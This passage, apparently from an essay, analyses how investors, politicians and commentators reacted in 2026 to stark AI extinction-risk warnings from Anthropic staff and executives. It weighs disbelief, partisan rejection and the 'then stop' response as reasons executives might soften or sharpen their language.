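The only sign of a market reaction concerns the executives' call for a slowdown. Business Today reported that the call worried investors and that many sold shares, but gave no figures. Investors have a reason to dislike slower development, whereas a small chance of extinction gives them no reason to prefer one share over another. The employees' words could have cost Anthropic more if David Sacks had gotten his way. He wrote that the company's share sale must be paused until the whistleblower's claims had been investigated, but Anthropic went ahead with it.

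In Washington, the blunt warnings initially reached members of both parties. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan used the resignations to argue for her FRONTIER Act. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, dismissed Coxon's message as a "doom loop", though his department was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic. Trump's "hoax" remarks came after the executives had joined in, and he attacked Amodei personally. If sober language prevented polarization, we'd expect Trump to have reacted more mildly to Amodei than to Coxon.

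### Disbelief, partisan rejection and "then stop"

People who fear that stark language will backfire often mean different things. Listeners may decide the danger isn't real, reject the warning because of who else believes it, or accept it and ask why the speaker is still building AI. All three reactions appeared in 2026, and they have different consequences for safety.

Disbelief was common, but it didn't always lead people to oppose regulation. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, said he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI would kill all humans, yet he considered cyberattacks and disinformation serious risks. Thomas Claburn of The Register found Coxon and Hubinger unpersuasive but still wanted laws that would jail executives when their models do harm. Putting a number on the risk may increase this disbelief, because it gives critics something specific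 to call unscientific, but doubters may still support rules against AI's smaller dangers.

Partisan rejection does more damage, because it can stop a law that most people support. Trump and Sacks led such a rejection, and by the end of the month conservatives were much less worried than liberals. Stark language doesn't seem to have been the main cause, since Trump would probably have objected to a politely worded request for limits too. Some Republicans who heard the warnings still wanted controls, including Senator John Kennedy, who proposed a kill-switch bill. The experiment on climate corrections suggests that conservatives like him would do more to persuade other conservatives than blunter words from Amodei would.

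Stark language seems most likely to strengthen the "then stop" reaction. An executive who says AI brings serious risks can add that his company manages them, but it is much harder to say "there is a 20 percent chance that this kills everyone" and then announce a new model. When Christiano told his audience that developing AI as quickly as possible would be like tossing a coin on a takeover, Wilkins asked why people like him don't spend every waking hour "ripping the wires out of the walls". In September, JD Vance had told the companies to stop, and Sacks also argued that companies with dangerous unreleased models should slow down themselves instead of asking the government to intervene.

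The "then stop" reaction gives an executive a reason to choose softer words. For safety advocates, it is partly a success, since the listener has accepted the danger and wants something done. But the demand falls on one company rather than all of them, and it can excuse the government from acting. An executive could avoid some of this by saying what would make everyone stop and asking for it in the same sentence as the number. Krueger would presumably welcome that, but Amodei couldn't easily do it, because he opposes a halt. The reaction also makes a stark warning better evidence of sincerity than another essay about serious risks, because an insincere executive would avoid a statement that makes his company look indefensible.

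Blunt employees may also make measured executives more persuasive. In two online experiments, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) found that people supported the moderate part of a protest movement more when another part used radical tactics. Radical demands alone didn't have this effect. Coxon used no radical tactics beyond quitting his job, so the finding gives only slight reason to think he made Amodei's proposal look reasonable. The order of events is consistent with that effect, though. Coxon suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities, and four days later Amodei asked for something milder and won the support of his two main rivals.
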